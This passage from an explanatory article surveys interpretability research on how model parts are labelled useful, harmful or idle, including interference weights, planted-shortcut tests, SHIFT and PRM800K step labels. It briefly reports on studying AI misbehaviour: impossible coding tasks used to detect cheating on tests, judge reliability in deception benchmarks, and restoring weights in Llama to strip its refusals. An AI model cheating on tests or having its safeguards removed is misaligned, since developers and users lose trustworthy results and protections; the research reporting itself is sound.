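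The researchers say they can't rule out a single compact algorithm alongside these rules. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that an algorithm might look just like this set of rules. A typical program for finding legal moves checks squares one at a time in a loop. If a network did all the checks at once, an observer would see many small local rules and no loop. On this view, the test is whether a short description could generate all the rules. The objection applies equally to arithmetic, where nearly any calculation can be broken down into enough small rules.

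The Othello ablations show why it is hard to tell from what a neuron detects whether it is useful. In the middle layers, switching off a neuron that detects legal arrangements lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average. In the last layer, switching off such a neuron raised it by 15%, so these neurons suppress legal moves. Suppressing legal moves may still be useful, because the model trained on random games and its best strategy is to give every legal move the same probability. The researchers suggest that the last layer lowers the probability of moves that would otherwise get too much. Judged by their effect on the training loss, these neurons might therefore be labelled helpful.

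## Helpful, harmful and idle weights in a one-layer language model

The last-layer Othello neurons looked harmful when judged by a single move and possibly helpful when judged by the training loss. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, used the loss as its main test. It split a small language model into individual connections and measured how much each one changes the model's output and whether removing it makes the predictions better or worse.

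A connection is a smaller unit than a heuristic. It is only the strength with which one part of a model affects another, and most rules would need many connections. An arithmetic neuron, by contrast, could carry something like a rule, such as favouring results between 150 and 180.

### A continuation that never occurs

The model is a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. It reads text as tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. To predict the next token, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher logit gives a token a higher probability.

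Despite its small size, the model can finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter, by predicting "E" after "IN". The logits are a sum of three contributions: one directly from the current token and its position, one from earlier tokens through attention, and one from the MLP. The direct contribution is highest for " Mrs", the attention contribution for "ely", and the MLP contribution for "ATION", which would produce the non-word ACETYLCHOLINATION. "E" has the highest total because it is the one continuation that gets a fairly high score from all three.

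Turner and colleagues then looked at the part of the direct contribution that comes from the token "IN". Its strongest connection is to "utions", as in "solutions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so it is odd that training produced this connection at all, let alone made it the strongest.

### Virtual weights and interference

The connection from "IN" to "utions" is what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls a virtual weight. The parts of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers (256 in this model) that each part reads from and adds to. The token "IN" writes 256 numbers into the stream, and each possible next token has another 256 for reading it. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the virtual weight from the first token to the second. This weight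 describes exactly how much "IN" raises or lowers the second token's logit by the direct route, though the model doesn't store it anywhere.

The model has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, virtual weights from current tokens to next tokens, but only 2 × 4,096 × 256, or about 2.1 million, parameters to set them. Training therefore can't choose each virtual weight separately. Changing one of the numbers that "IN" writes generally changes all 4,096 of its connections.

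Suppose the stream had two numbers instead of 256, with "E" reading only the first and "T" only the second. "IN" should promote both tokens, so it writes (1, 1), and its virtual weights to "E" and "T" are both 1. "utions" has to respond to various other tokens, so it reads the stream with (0.8, 0.6). Its virtual weight from "IN" is then 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, the largest of the three, although nothing in the data favoured that connection.

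*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn to represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, by giving the features directions that are almost perpendicular. This is called superposition. The slight overlap between directions causes errors, but if features are rarely active at the same time, the errors can harm performance less than leaving some features out.

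In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) pointed out that the connections between such features must also be packed together. They considered two ways to define the unwanted connections. One compares the model's weights with the ideal weights it would have if it had enough room. The other removes a weight and measures the change in loss. Turner and colleagues use the second, and they call a virtual weight interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

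Olah and colleagues found some support for the second definition in a case where the answers were known. They trained a small network to imitate a larger calculation that they had written themselves, squeezing 128 features through 16 dimensions. A weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the calculation. In a simpler version, they compared two copies trained from different random seeds. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. If language models behave the same way, a copy of Turner and colleagues' model trained from a different seed would probably have odd connections too, but not the one from "IN" to "utions". Olah and colleagues call their results very preliminary and ask readers to hold all of them with low confidence.

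Accidental connections can be helpful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, the overlap between them can reinforce the right signal. A definition based on the loss still works in this case, because it counts a connection that lowers the loss as helpful even if the connection is accidental.

### Effectiveness

Direct connections between tokens are easy to interpret. The MLP is harder because its neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. To include it, Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder, a second network that reproduces the MLP's output using 4,096 features, most of them easier to interpret than neurons. They then computed every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits, including those that pass through attention or determine where the model attends. This turned the model's 2.9 million parameters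 into about 331 million virtual weights.

The first score, effectiveness, estimates how far the model's output would move if one weight were missing. Let $p$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the possible next tokens, and let $a$ be the list of amounts that the weight adds to their logits. Then

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_p(a)$ is the variance of those amounts, weighted by the probabilities, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. The formula approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here the model's output with and without the weight. A weight that added the same amount to every logit would have a variance of zero, which is right, because it would leave the probabilities unchanged.

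For a weight $w$ that leads to a single token $j$, the formula becomes

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is how active the source is. For a direct connection from "IN", $s$ is 1 when "IN" is the current token and 0 otherwise.

If only the tokens "T", "E" and "utions" could come after "IN", the model might give them probabilities of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01. With the virtual weights from the invented example, the effectiveness for "E" at this position would then be ½ × 1² × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.105.

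| Next token | Virtual weight | Probability | Effectiveness | Exact divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.107 | 0.117 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.105 | 0.090 |
| utions | 1.4 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

The weight to "utions" is the largest, but it has less than a tenth of the effect of either of the others. The rest of the model makes "utions" so unlikely that raising its logit hardly matters. As the last column shows, the estimate is rough for weights this large, but it still separates the strong connections from the weak one.

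These values apply only where "IN" is the current token. If "IN" appeared once in a thousand tokens, with the same probabilities each time, averaging over all the text would divide the values by a thousand. A weight can therefore score low because it is rarely used, because its target is never plausible when it is used, or because it is small.

### Helpfulness

Effectiveness has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a weight's influence is good or bad. The second score, helpfulness, is the average change in loss when a weight is removed. The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next, measured in nats. If removing a weight raises the loss, the weight was helping.

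For a weight that leads to a single token $j$, Turner and colleagues can calculate the change exactly. Removing the weight multiplies $p_j$ by $e^{-sw}$ and leaves the other probabilities alone, so their sum changes from 1 to

$$R = (1 - p_j) + p_j\,e^{-sw}$$

Dividing every probability by $R$ makes them add up to 1 again. The loss therefore changes by $\ln R + sw$ if $j$ comes next, and by $\ln R$ if any other token does. In the example, removing the weight from "IN" to "E" raises the loss by 0.79 nats if the next token is "E", and lowers it by 0.21 nats if the next token is "T". If "E" actually follows 30% of the time, removing the weight raises the average loss by 0.3 × 0.79 − 0.7 × 0.21, or about 0.09 nats, so the weight is helpful overall. It would be harmful if "E" followed less than about 21% of the time.

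The token "utions" never comes next, so removing the weight to it lowers the loss every time, by about 0.008 nats.

The helpfulness of "E", +0.09, equals the exact divergence in the table. The two always match when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies, because any change would then make the predictions worse. A weight can be harmful on average only where the model's probabilities are wrong, as is the 1% chance it assigns to "utions" here.

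### How the groups fit the working labels

In the terms used for the other cases, a weight with positive helpfulness is useful, one with negative helpfulness is misleading, and one with almost no effectiveness is an idle dead end. Turner and colleagues call both misleading and idle weights "interference".

"Misleading" fits least well, because a rule can be called misleading even if it helps elsewhere. By that standard, the weight from "IN" to "E" is misleading whenever "T" comes next, and almost any weight with a noticeable effect would also count as misleading. Helpfulness avoids this problem by subtracting the harm from the benefit, with each token of text counting equally.

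The harmful weights also differ in origin from the misleading heuristics in the earlier cases. Models trained on MNLI learned the word-overlap rule because it gave the right answer for most of the pairs it covered. The connection from "IN" to "utions" never gave a right answer, but arose as a side effect of connections that did.

Helpfulness is therefore also the wrong measure for finding shortcuts. Turner and colleagues measured it on text from the same source as the training data, where a shortcut, by definition, does well. The connections behind the overlap rule would probably have scored as helpful on MNLI, and the problem would have appeared only on data like HANS.

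Similarly, a weight labelled a "dead end" because it is idle on this text may not be idle on other text. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. They think it likely that researchers checking a model's alignment can mostly ignore interference, but they aren't fully convinced.

### Four sets of connections

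The measurements for "IN" look much like the invented example. The weight from "IN" to "utions" has about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the most effective weights from "IN", and its helpfulness is negative. When Turner and colleagues ranked the connections by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second. The others near the top were also upper-case continuations easy to pronounce after "IN".

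Large virtual weights can be very helpful and are not generally noise. One transcoder feature, for example, responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights promote the full stop used in East Asian writing and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, while its strongest negative weights suppress Latin-script tokens such as " European". Re-ranking the feature's weights by effectiveness hardly changes the top of the list.

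A feature for the ends of words in European languages, mainly French, falls between the two. Its largest weights promote Arabic-script tokens and are both ineffective and harmful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves these down, but some of the most harmful weights remain mixed in with the helpful ones, because harmful weights can also be effective.

These three examples concern connections that lead straight to the output. Turner and colleagues also studied the inputs to a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from position in the text, but position reaches the feature by two routes, directly and through attention, and the two almost cancel out. Anyone judging the connections by size would therefore overestimate how much the feature depends on position. The line-break token has only a weak positive connection to the feature, while other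 whitespace tokens have strongly negative ones.

The negative connections were the important ones, ranking near the top on both effectiveness and helpfulness. Line breaks and other whitespace both receive signals through attention that the surrounding text is code. The negative weights mean that the feature needs a stronger signal before it responds to a space or a tab, so in practice it responds to line breaks. None of these weights would make sense as a rule on its own, which is another reason to distinguish connections from heuristics.

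### Sampling 331 million weights

Turner and colleagues computed the effectiveness of every virtual weight over about 537 million tokens of text. Helpfulness takes too much computation to measure for every weight, because for weights that don't lead directly to the output, measuring it requires running the model again with the weight removed. They therefore measured helpfulness on samples, using a billion tokens.

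The first sample, of 1,111 weights, deliberately includes many highly effective ones. The least effective weights necessarily have a helpfulness close to zero. Helpful and harmful weights are mixed in the middle range of effectiveness, and only helpful weights remain at the top. Within each of the six families of virtual weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. One would expect this because training puts strong pressure on the weights that affect the loss most and very little on those that barely affect the output.

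The second sample was random, so it better reflects the overall proportions. Of its 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% were dead. That leaves about 40% that were harmful on average.

The sample contains similar numbers of helpful and harmful weights, but the helpful ones have more influence overall, with a total helpfulness about 13 times the total for the harmful ones. Many of the values are so close to zero that their sign is uncertain, although Turner and colleagues report that tens of percent of the weights remain helpful when they count only those whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

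Statistical significance doesn't show that a weight matters, because with a billion tokens even a tiny effect can be significant. Guessing uniformly among 4,096 tokens would give a loss of 8.32 nats, and the trained model's loss is 3.38, an improvement of 4.94 nats. If all the virtual weights shared equally in that improvement, each would contribute about 0.000000015 nats.

A typical weight's effect also varied a lot between batches of text. When Turner and colleagues split the text into batches of 16,384 tokens, it helped on some and hurt on others, even if its overall mean was clearly positive. Whether a weight is labelled helpful or harmful may therefore depend on the mixture of text. A weight that helps in academic titles and hurts in code could go from helpful to harmful if the proportion of code increased, though Turner and colleagues don't test this.

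### Removing weights in bulk

If most weights are idle, removing them together should do little damage. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text not used in training.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability, on a geometric average. Removing the smallest virtual weights first did much more damage at every level than removing the least effective ones first. Removing 99% of the weights seriously harmed the model with either method.

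Comparing these results with the random sample shows that the labels overlap. About 48% of the weights are helpful by the sign of their mean, but the model does almost as well with only 30% of its weights. So at least 18% of all the weights are helpful by this measure but can be removed with almost no loss in performance. Whether to call them useful or idle depends on how much a weight must help to count as useful.

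The data show no clear boundary between effective and idle weights. Among the connections from "IN", effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude, and the median is about 10,000 times lower than the maximum, with no gap between an effective group and an ineffective one. The 12.7% of weights called "dead" and the 70% that can be removed with little loss are two estimates of how many weights are idle, and the second depends on how much loss one accepts.

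Labelling weights one at a time also ignores how they interact. Two weights that do the same job might each look idle because the other still does it, but removing both could raise the loss considerably. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the earlier toy-model work in *Matryoshka attribution*. They built their own version of the toy model and trained a ranking of its weights directly, by repeatedly suppressing many weights at once and adjusting the ranking to keep the loss low. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all the weights. This suggests that the interference weights in the toy model do measurable harm as a group, and that a good enough ranking can be used to remove them.

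One reservation about that result is that Arora and colleagues had to freeze one of the model's two weight matrices to reproduce the behaviour that Olah and colleagues had described. Another is that they didn't run the test on the one-layer language model. Turner and colleagues accept that removing weights together from that model may have effects that their scores don't predict.

### Dependence on the chosen units

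Removing interference left too many connections for a person to read like a program, although Turner and colleagues had hoped it would leave only a small set. The heaviest cut in the table leaves 15% of the virtual weights, which is about 50 million, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Preserving 90% of the total positive helpfulness would take only 2.4% of the sampled weights, but that share would still be about 8 million weights in the whole model.

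They attribute this mainly to the basis, the choice of units whose connections they measured. The same model can have many important connections in one basis and few in another. Suppose it has learned that a token that ends a word is usually followed by one that begins a new word. If the units are individual tokens, this regularity is spread over a huge number of small weights, one for each pair of tokens, but it might be a single large weight if the units are "ends a word" and "begins a word". A label such as "helpful" or "idle" therefore applies to a connection between two particular units, and that connection may have no counterpart in another basis.

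The transcoder adds some uncertainty. It doesn't reproduce the MLP perfectly, so Turner and colleagues add the remaining error back in without scoring it. Several of its features still respond to unrelated things, and the attention heads may too. The "utions" example avoids these doubts because it is a direct connection from a token to a logit, and no one disputes what those units are. It is therefore the study's best evidence that a trained language model contains harmful interference.

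All of this is much harder in larger models because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were already extracting tens of millions of features from a model and might eventually need billions. Ten million features would give about 100 trillion pairs, and measuring helpfulness would mean testing the removal of each one. Turner and colleagues say that effectiveness doesn't scale well to frontier models either, except perhaps for connections to the output, and that approximations that need less computation will be necessary.

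One way to reduce the computation is to score a model's own parameters instead of the virtual weights between its features. Arora and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to find which of the changes made during its later training cause it to refuse requests. Restoring 1% of its weights to their earlier values removed the refusals while preserving its other abilities. They ranked the weights in a model thousands of times larger than the one-layer transformer, but only for one behaviour, and a parameter that matters for refusals has no readable meaning, unlike a virtual weight such as "from 'IN' to 'utions'".

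## Planted shortcuts as a test of those who assign labels

Olah and colleagues wrote the calculation that their toy network imitated, so they knew which weights belonged to it and could check their definition of interference. Most annotators of heuristics have no known correct answers to check against. For example, nobody knew the correct labels for the ImageNet features that the crowdworkers labelled or the arithmetic neurons that the algorithm labelled.

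Researchers can test annotators by planting a shortcut. They add a cue to the training data that gives away the answer, such as a hospital tag on every X-ray of one class, and train a model on that data. An annotator then tries to work out what the model relies on. Because the researchers know about the tag, they can measure how often the annotator finds it. They can also train a second model without the tag and count false alarms. Coding tasks designed to be impossible provide a known answer too, because any solution that passes the tests must have cheated.

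A model may not learn a cue that researchers plant in the data, so they have to check separately whether it did. They also know the right label only for the cue they planted. If the model has picked up another shortcut from the original data, an annotator who finds it will seem wrong.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses planted cues to test whether explanation methods would reveal a shortcut to someone who didn't already suspect it. These methods are meant to show what a model's answers depend on. The paper gives the example of an engineer who receives a model for diagnosing knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

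They trained models to sort hand X-rays by age group, knee X-rays by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dogs by breed. The planted cues were a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue marked a single class; in the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

To check whether a model used its cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had not assigned to the marked class and measured the share it then assigned to that class. They called a model "spurious" if the share was above 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

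They tested three types of explanation:

- Feature attribution produces a heatmap of the pixels that matter most to the model's answer. They tried four versions.
- Concept activation measures how sensitive the model's score for a class is to a concept, such as a wrist or a tag. The user has to choose the concept and supply example images.
- Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the model's loss on a given image.

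Adebayo and colleagues calculated how visually similar each heatmap was to an ideal one that highlights only the tag. The table gives the average similarity on tagged images, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Heatmap method | Hands, model uses tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
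| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag whether the model used it or ignored it, and for the dogs the two cases were hard to tell apart. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. For the blurred background, the heatmaps of models that used the cue scored only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks.

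An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at images without it. On those images, the heatmaps of the normal and spurious models had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backprop and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps wouldn't reveal the problem. By their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so most of the heatmaps did differ between the two models. But the engineer has only one model and no way of knowing that its heatmaps should look different.

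When the user tested for the planted cues, concept activation detected the tag and the stripes but had trouble with the blur. When the user tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results didn't distinguish the spurious model from the normal one. The researchers also tried a variant that cuts images into segments and proposes its own concepts, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes or the blur.

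Training point ranking could reveal the cue if the user started from an image that contained it, because more of the top-ranked training images also contained the cue. A standard quality check for this method measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the test image. But that share rose when the model used the shortcut, so a user who relied on the check would have trusted the spurious model more.

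### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious signals. A control condition showed only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

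| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and concept activation gave the spurious model a median rating below the midpoint. They knew what to look for and had a tool that tests for it directly, so they were confirming a suspicion they already had.

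The explanations had some use even without a warning. Unwarned participants gave the spurious model a 3 with any of the three explanations and a 4 without one, and the researchers mark the lower ratings as statistically significant. Heatmaps and concept activation made people somewhat more cautious about the spurious model, while training point ranking left them equally cautious about both models.

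These results cover only image classifiers and a few explanation methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods when the user doesn't know the cue. It argues, more optimistically, that some of them may be effective.

### Professors, nurses and 67 features

Heatmaps show which parts of an input a model relies on, but an annotator could also read the model's internal features one at a time. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a procedure called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming).

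They used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. For training, they kept only male professors and female nurses. On this data, a rule based on gender and a rule based on profession give the same answer every time, just as position and shape did for the stars and moons. For testing, they used equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

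The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. To get readable features, Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. They then looked for the features that mattered to the classifier. The effect of a feature $f$ on a biography $x$ with training label $y$ is

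$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid f = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$$

where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the label. Suppose that probability is 0.9 normally and 0.6 when the feature is set to zero. The effect is then −ln 0.6 + ln 0.9, or about 0.41. Calculating this separately for every feature would take too long, so the researchers used an approximation based on gradients. They kept 67 features with large effects.

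Next, they interpreted each feature from the texts that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero and, as an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
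|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy measures how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so about 50% is ideal here. The last column is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

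The original classifier had mostly learned gender, and removing the 55 features nearly eliminated that dependence. Marks and colleagues had selected all 67 features for their effect on the classifier, so even those labelled "irrelevant" affected its output. The 55 were misleading as a group, but the accuracy figures can't show whether each label was right.

### A method that knows the planted cue

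The fourth row of the table shows a comparison method that uses information unavailable to SHIFT. It removes the 55 of the same 67 features that contribute most to gender accuracy on the balanced data. It matched SHIFT on profession accuracy but did worse on the worst-performing group. Marks and colleagues conclude that their own judgements were highly informative.

The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Any two choices of 55 features from 67 share at least 43, so similar results are unsurprising. The number 55 also came from the human judgements. Marks and colleagues don't describe a comparison with removing 55 of the features at random, which would show how much the judgements added. The gender-based choice also isn't a true upper limit, because it ignores how much each feature contributes to recognising the profession.

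A bigger reservation is that Marks and colleagues set up the gender cue and then interpreted the features themselves. They designed SHIFT for shortcuts that nobody knows about in advance, but this experiment didn't test that. In the dog-breed study, a warning led people using concept activation to reject a spurious model rather than just doubt it. Someone who didn't know about the gender cue might well have noticed that so many features concerned gender, but a shortcut carried by two or three features would be easier to miss.

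Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons instead of autoencoder features, but gave up because almost none of the neurons were interpretable. Their choice of neurons may have contributed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons could account for almost all of a larger model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement if they measured activations inside the MLP rather than at its output. That was about as few as the number of autoencoder features needed. They didn't test the profession classifier, and even a small set of neurons may be hard to interpret.

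### SHIFT without a human reader

Reading features takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the procedure. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes a version in which a language model picks out the features unrelated to the profession. It also describes a version without a judge, in which a probe is trained to predict the planted cue and the features that contribute most to its prediction are removed.

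*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, adopted the version without a judge to avoid the cost and possible biases of a language model. The researchers report that both people and a language model found the selected features interpretable and well matched to the target concept. But this version of SHIFT no longer tests an annotator, because the program already knows the cue. It tests whether an autoencoder has separate features for gender and profession. The score is

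$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the features are gone, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. Applied to the results of Marks and colleagues, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, for SHIFT without retraining.

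The automated score is unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on the same autoencoder. With 500 features removed, the average was 0.351, and two autoencoders tested once each would have to differ by at least 0.086 for the difference to be meaningful. The score also fell as autoencoders trained for longer, which would imply that training makes them worse. With only ten features removed, it still fell for two of the four autoencoders in one comparison.

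Chanin then checked the benchmark against known features by generating artificial activations from 16,384 of them and training autoencoders on those activations. When the test removed many features, scores tended to be lower for autoencoders that had recovered the true features better. Chanin advises against using the score to evaluate autoencoders. The audit didn't cover the version of SHIFT that uses a human reader, but that version also relies on accuracy after ablation as its evidence that the labels were right.

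### Descriptions written by language models

Researchers use language models as annotators when they need descriptions of thousands of features. Typically, one model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description. A second model, or the same one again, then uses only the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature.

In *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025), for instance, the model wrote each description from 10 examples. It then judged five new examples that activated the feature and five that didn't. The researchers kept a description if its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was above 0.9.

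With so few test examples, this threshold is less strict than it sounds. A description with one false alarm passes with an F1 score of 10/11, or 0.91, while one with a single miss fails with 8/9, or 0.89. The test therefore favours descriptions that are slightly too broad over those that are slightly too narrow, and those that passed with 0.91 include "Human-related Processes" and "Natural Phenomena and Processes". A description that led to the right prediction 80% of the time, independently for each example, would still pass about one time in four.

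A model that assigns labels may also be allowed to decline. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, had GPT-4o-mini answer "Unlabelable" when a feature's top sentences had no common thread. One feature that did get a label, "Rosetta & Rose Entities", may simply respond to the letters "Rose", since its top sentences were about translation software called Rosetta and a school called Rosemont.

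Automated descriptions are fairly repeatable. When Chanin reran the procedure five times on one autoencoder, the average score was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. This average covers many features, so it is weak evidence about any one description, and a procedure can make the same mistakes every time. Chanin couldn't check the descriptions against the artificial features, because those features don't correspond to anything in natural language.

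Even a perfect description of a feature covers only what it responds to. A feature for "words associated with women" is misleading in a classifier meant to recognise professions, useful in one meant to recognise gender, and has no effect in one that gives it no weight. In SHIFT, a person who knows the classifier's purpose decides whether to keep the feature. A language model could decide too, but only if someone told it the purpose.

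Researchers usually justify trusting a language model's judgement by showing that it agrees with people. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined such claims in research on deception and other misbehaviour by AI models. The reported agreement between DeceptionBench's judge and human annotators was 97.1%, but 18% of the benchmark's scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to decide the right answer. For MASK, another benchmark, the reported agreement was 86.4%, but other researchers found systematic flaws in its labelling procedure. Raw percentages like these also don't account for chance agreement.

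Small changes to the judge also affect the results. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of model answers several times, varying the judge model and the treatment of borderline scores. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. All of these figures concern judgements about a model's answers, so they are only indirect evidence about labels for features. But a judge that classifies features as irrelevant to a profession also needs a cutoff, and changing that cutoff could change which features it removes.

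### Whether planted cues are too easy

A planted hospital tag is simpler than most shortcuts that models learn by themselves. It sits in one place, has nothing to do with the task, and appears with only one class. The word-overlap rule in language inference, by contrast, depended on both sentences and had exceptions in the training data. An annotator who finds the tag might therefore miss a shortcut that a model learned by itself.

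Planted cues provide some evidence that less conspicuous cues are harder to find. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, the heatmaps came much closer to the ideal for the tag than for the blur. If this pattern holds generally, failures on planted cues are more informative than successes, because people who overlook a tag will probably overlook something subtler.

The gender cue in SHIFT is closer to a natural cue. The biographies and their gendered language were real. Marks and colleagues created only the perfect correlation between gender and profession, by choosing which biographies to include. This correlation makes the problem harder in one respect, because the training data contain no exceptions from which a method could learn that gender is the wrong rule.

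Annotators can also find shortcuts that nobody planted, such as the use of bird feeders to predict "hummingbird", which Neuhaus and colleagues found. But without a full list of the shortcuts, they can't tell how many others they have missed.

Natural cues are also harder to deal with because removing them may be the wrong response. Joshi and colleagues could safely erase the exclamation marks they had planted, but not word overlap. SHIFT lets its reader either keep or remove a feature, which works for gender because a person's profession doesn't depend on it. Keeping a feature for "not" in an inference model could preserve the negation shortcut, but removing it would take away something that any correct rule needs.

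## Useful, wrong and dead-end steps in written reasoning

Marks and colleagues had to work out what each feature did from the texts that activated it, but an annotator can read a step of written reasoning directly. Developers now train many language models to write out their reasoning before they answer. These models learn general moves, such as checking a result, setting a subgoal, or backtracking (giving up on an approach and returning to an earlier point).

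These moves are heuristics. Backtracking, for example, helps a model that has gone wrong but wastes effort if the model was about to succeed. Evaluators usually label one use of a move in one solution, not the move in general. "Dead end" therefore describes a single attempt here, whereas in the earlier cases it described properties of a model, such as idle weights and vestigial arithmetic heuristics.

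### Three labels for each step

The best-known step labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) of OpenAI introduced in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains about 800,000 labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The researchers used the labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution rather than only its final answer.

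Labellers gave each step one of three ratings:

- Neutral (0) if it was correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contained only calculations that were easy to check.
- Positive (+1) if it met the same conditions and also made progress towards the solution.
- Negative (−1) in all other cases.

These ratings correspond only loosely to "dead end", "useful" and "misleading". For example, a correct step gets a negative rating if its calculations are too hard to check. The neutral rating can cover both harmless and misleading steps, because the paper describes it in two ways. The list above follows the appendix. In the main text, neutral indicates ambiguity, and labellers may use it for a step that is "subtly misleading" or for a poor suggestion that is technically valid.

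OpenAI's page for the dataset shows a labelled solution to the problem of finding the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The model first restates the problem, which gets a 0. It then proposes factoring both numbers into primes, which also gets a 0, although the reference solution uses the same method. In the third step, the model writes that 200,000 is 2⁹ × 5⁴, which is actually 320,000, and this gets a −1. In the main phase of the project, a labeller's task ended at the first negative step, so the next ten steps, which factor 20! correctly, have no labels.

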